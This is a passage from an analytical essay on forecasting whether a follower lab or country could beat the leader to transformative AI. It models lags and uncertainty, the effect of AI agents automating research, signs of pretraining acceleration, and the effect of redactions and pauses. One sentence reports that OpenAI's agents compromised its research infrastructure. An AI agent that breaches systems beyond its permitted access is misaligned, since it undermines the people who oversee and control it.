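Suppose a follower trails the leader by 4.4 months and is expected to reach the threshold 4.4 months later. Neither date is certain, so assume that each actor's arrival date has an independent error with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ months. The difference between two such errors has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. The follower's chance of arriving first is therefore

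$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{-4.4}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the given value. With $\sigma = 6$, this is $\Phi(-0.52) \approx 30\%$. The table also shows what happens if a lack of openness costs the follower another month, or if the leader has three months of progress that outsiders can't see.

| Follower's expected lag | $\sigma$ = 3 months | $\sigma$ = 6 months | $\sigma$ = 12 months |
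|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 months, as measured | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| 5.4 months, with a loss from lack of openness | 10% | 26% | 38% |
| 7.4 months, with hidden progress by the leader | 4% | 19% | 33% |

The sizes of the errors are assumptions, and the errors probably grow the further away the event is. A standard deviation of three months might suit a milestone next year but would be far too small for one in 2032. Past forecasts are another reason for caution, since Toner, Xiao and Ding's estimate of China's lag turned out to be at least six months too long.

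If the forecast error is 12 months, losing a month to lack of openness changes the follower's chance of reaching transformative AI first by only about two percentage points. Distant forecasts have larger errors, so openness matters least for them, unless its effect on progress accumulates over many years.

The assumption that the two errors are independent is also doubtful. A shortage of chips or an unexpectedly hard technical problem would delay everyone, and shared delays don't change who is first. If the errors had a correlation of 0.75, a standard deviation of 12 months would give the follower the same 30% chance of being first as independent errors with a standard deviation of six months.

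More followers make the leader less likely to win. With $\sigma = 6$, the leader beats one follower 70% of the time. Against four followers, each 4.4 months behind with independent errors, it arrives first about 41% of the time, and each follower has about a 15% chance. A forecast that a particular company will be first should therefore be less confident than a forecast that a country with several strong companies will be.

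### When AI systems do the research

The historical record comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. OpenAI's September 2026 account describes how quickly this changed there. Before June 2026, coding agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than its staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000.

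Agents' running time doesn't measure how much useful work they do. Of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours, over half needed at least one human intervention. People still chose the research priorities, and high-level planning made up a very small share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI also said that compute limits progress and might become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

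A simple economic model shows how automation could reduce the value of openness. Suppose research output depends equally on labour $L$ and the compute used for experiments $C$:

$$\text{output} = \sqrt{L \times C}$$

If people do all the work, doubling their number multiplies output by $\sqrt{2}$, a 41% increase. If agents do nearly all the work, doubling the chips can double both the labour and the experiments, and so double output. Having more chips then becomes more important relative to attracting researchers from abroad. Open discussion might also matter less if a company can test far more ideas by itself.

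Cotra uses the same model to estimate how much labour AI must already be adding at Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Better methods are only one source of improvement, so they would have to arrive two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally, this requires four to nine times as much labour, and Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because each new idea is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about 12 times. Anthropic also reported that contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. From this, Thomas Kwa, in METR's *Notes*, drew the much weaker conclusion that coding agents alone plausibly made individual researchers more than twice as productive.

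A short lag can grow quickly if one company's research accelerates and its rivals' does not. For example, a follower might be 4.4 months behind when the leader starts to progress twice as fast as the follower. After a year, the leader has made 24 months' worth of progress at the old speed and the follower has made 12, so the gap is 16.4 months of progress. The leader covers that gap in 8.2 months at its new speed, so the follower is now 8.2 months behind. A forecaster who still assumed a 4.4-month lag would overrate the follower.

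The other main evidence for acceleration is OpenAI's pretraining record. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the perplexity of OpenAI's models on the company's own code. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, here before the later stages of training, and a lower score is better. From these scores, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that log perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity fell by about 2% a year, then by about 14% a year.

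Automation may not be the reason. The LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years (*gw's Shortform*, 2026). A model finished around March 2026 may therefore have combined two years of ordinary human research, after which OpenAI could quickly use the compute it had accumulated. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact (reported in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI acknowledges that it had little test text.

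Perplexity also fails to capture large differences in capability. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. A laboratory could fall behind in pretraining and still have the better finished model.

Another LessWrong user, nostalgebraist, gives a similar explanation for Anthropic in a 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models sped up by about the same amount in late 2025, which may be the same gain arriving later. If so, Anthropic needed about a year to get the full benefit of an approach that DeepSeek had matched on some tests in 130 days. An ordinary delay in the spread of a method would then explain much of what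 looks like AI speeding up its own development.

METR saw more evidence than it could publish, so the redacted evidence may favour automation. Until other companies show similar data, a reasonable forecaster would give real weight to both explanations, and so allow for the lag doubling without assuming that it will.

### Why public signs arrive late

The best evidence about a company's progress may concern models that outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump with no lasting change in speed, but that adding its internal models makes the acceleration clear. OpenAI's record also included an unreleased model that was further ahead than GPT-6.2.

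Outsiders often can't check such evidence. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the measurements are getting harder to make, even with full access.

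Governments can also delay public evidence of a laboratory's progress. China requires security assessments before launch, so a Chinese laboratory may have a strong model for some time before the public can try it. Pachocki wants safety standards enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. Such standards would lengthen the delay between building a model and showing it if they applied to release, and would slow the leader if they applied to training.

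Companies may also slow themselves down. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. In August it put further security restrictions on its Astra models. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the Astra models' chip use fell by 59% in a week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. A forecaster should subtract less than the full length of a pause from a company's progress, because its researchers can use the chips for other work.

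Some new disclosures help forecasters without helping rivals much. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores would give competitors a clearer view of its position. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own curve. Such curves show a company's progress but not its methods. This kind of openness should make a forecast more precise without changing the predicted leader.

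### The case that ideas still spread

Ideas could still matter even if AI systems do most of the work. Anthropic's redactions suggest that its managers think rivals could use what it knows. Staff who leave also take know-how with them, whatever the company publishes. One useful idea can save a follower a lot of compute. On the assumptions above, a method that doubled training efficiency would be worth about 3.6 months.

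Followers also get some of the benefit of automation. They can buy access to the leaders' public models or run open-weight ones, so their agents may be only a few months behind those inside the leading laboratories. The leader's advantage is then the difference between its internal model and the best one its rivals can use, plus any extra compute it can give its agents.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) gives a reason why automation might not let one company pull far ahead. Anthropic's apparent doubling of speed is evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments prevents any large speedup. But compute could still become a bottleneck later, especially if many new methods work only in larger training runs. The leader would then have to wait for more chips, giving its followers time to catch up.

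These arguments support keeping a modest adjustment for the spread of ideas, mainly in favour of laboratories behind the leader. They don't support favouring the laboratory that publishes most, because a leaked or published idea helps anyone who can use it. Patel and Han measured the published gains in training runs of up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, at least a million times smaller than frontier runs, so the gains at the frontier may be quite different.

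### Observations that should change the forecast

The changes below apply to a follower that starts 4.4 months behind, with errors of six months. Their sizes are again judgements, except where they follow from the model.

| Observation | How to change the forecast |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model holds first place on private tests for three months | Stop treating open weights as a sign of lower rank |
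| A Chinese company trains a model with at least half the compute of the largest American run | Cut the part of its lag that comes from compute to about four months or less |
| Pretraining loss keeps falling at the 2026 rate through 2027, while compute grows no faster than before | Give more weight to automation and allow for a lag of about eight months |
| Pretraining loss returns to its earlier, slower trend | Give more weight to the view that OpenAI was catching up on delayed work |
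| An evaluator finds that the leader's internal model is three months further ahead than its public models suggest | Lower the follower's chance from 30% to 19% |
| The leader stops all frontier research for three months and the follower does not | Raise the follower's chance from 30% to about 43% |
| Followers take more than a year to match a capability whose method the leader kept secret | Give more weight to secrecy and less to leaks |
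| Leading laboratories in several countries adopt a method from a small group with little compute | Give more weight to publication openness and, if such groups are mostly in free countries, to information freedom |

The first two are the easiest to check, although checking the second requires a company to disclose the size of its training run. Evidence about internal models and secret methods will usually come late, from former staff, outside evaluators or the companies themselves.
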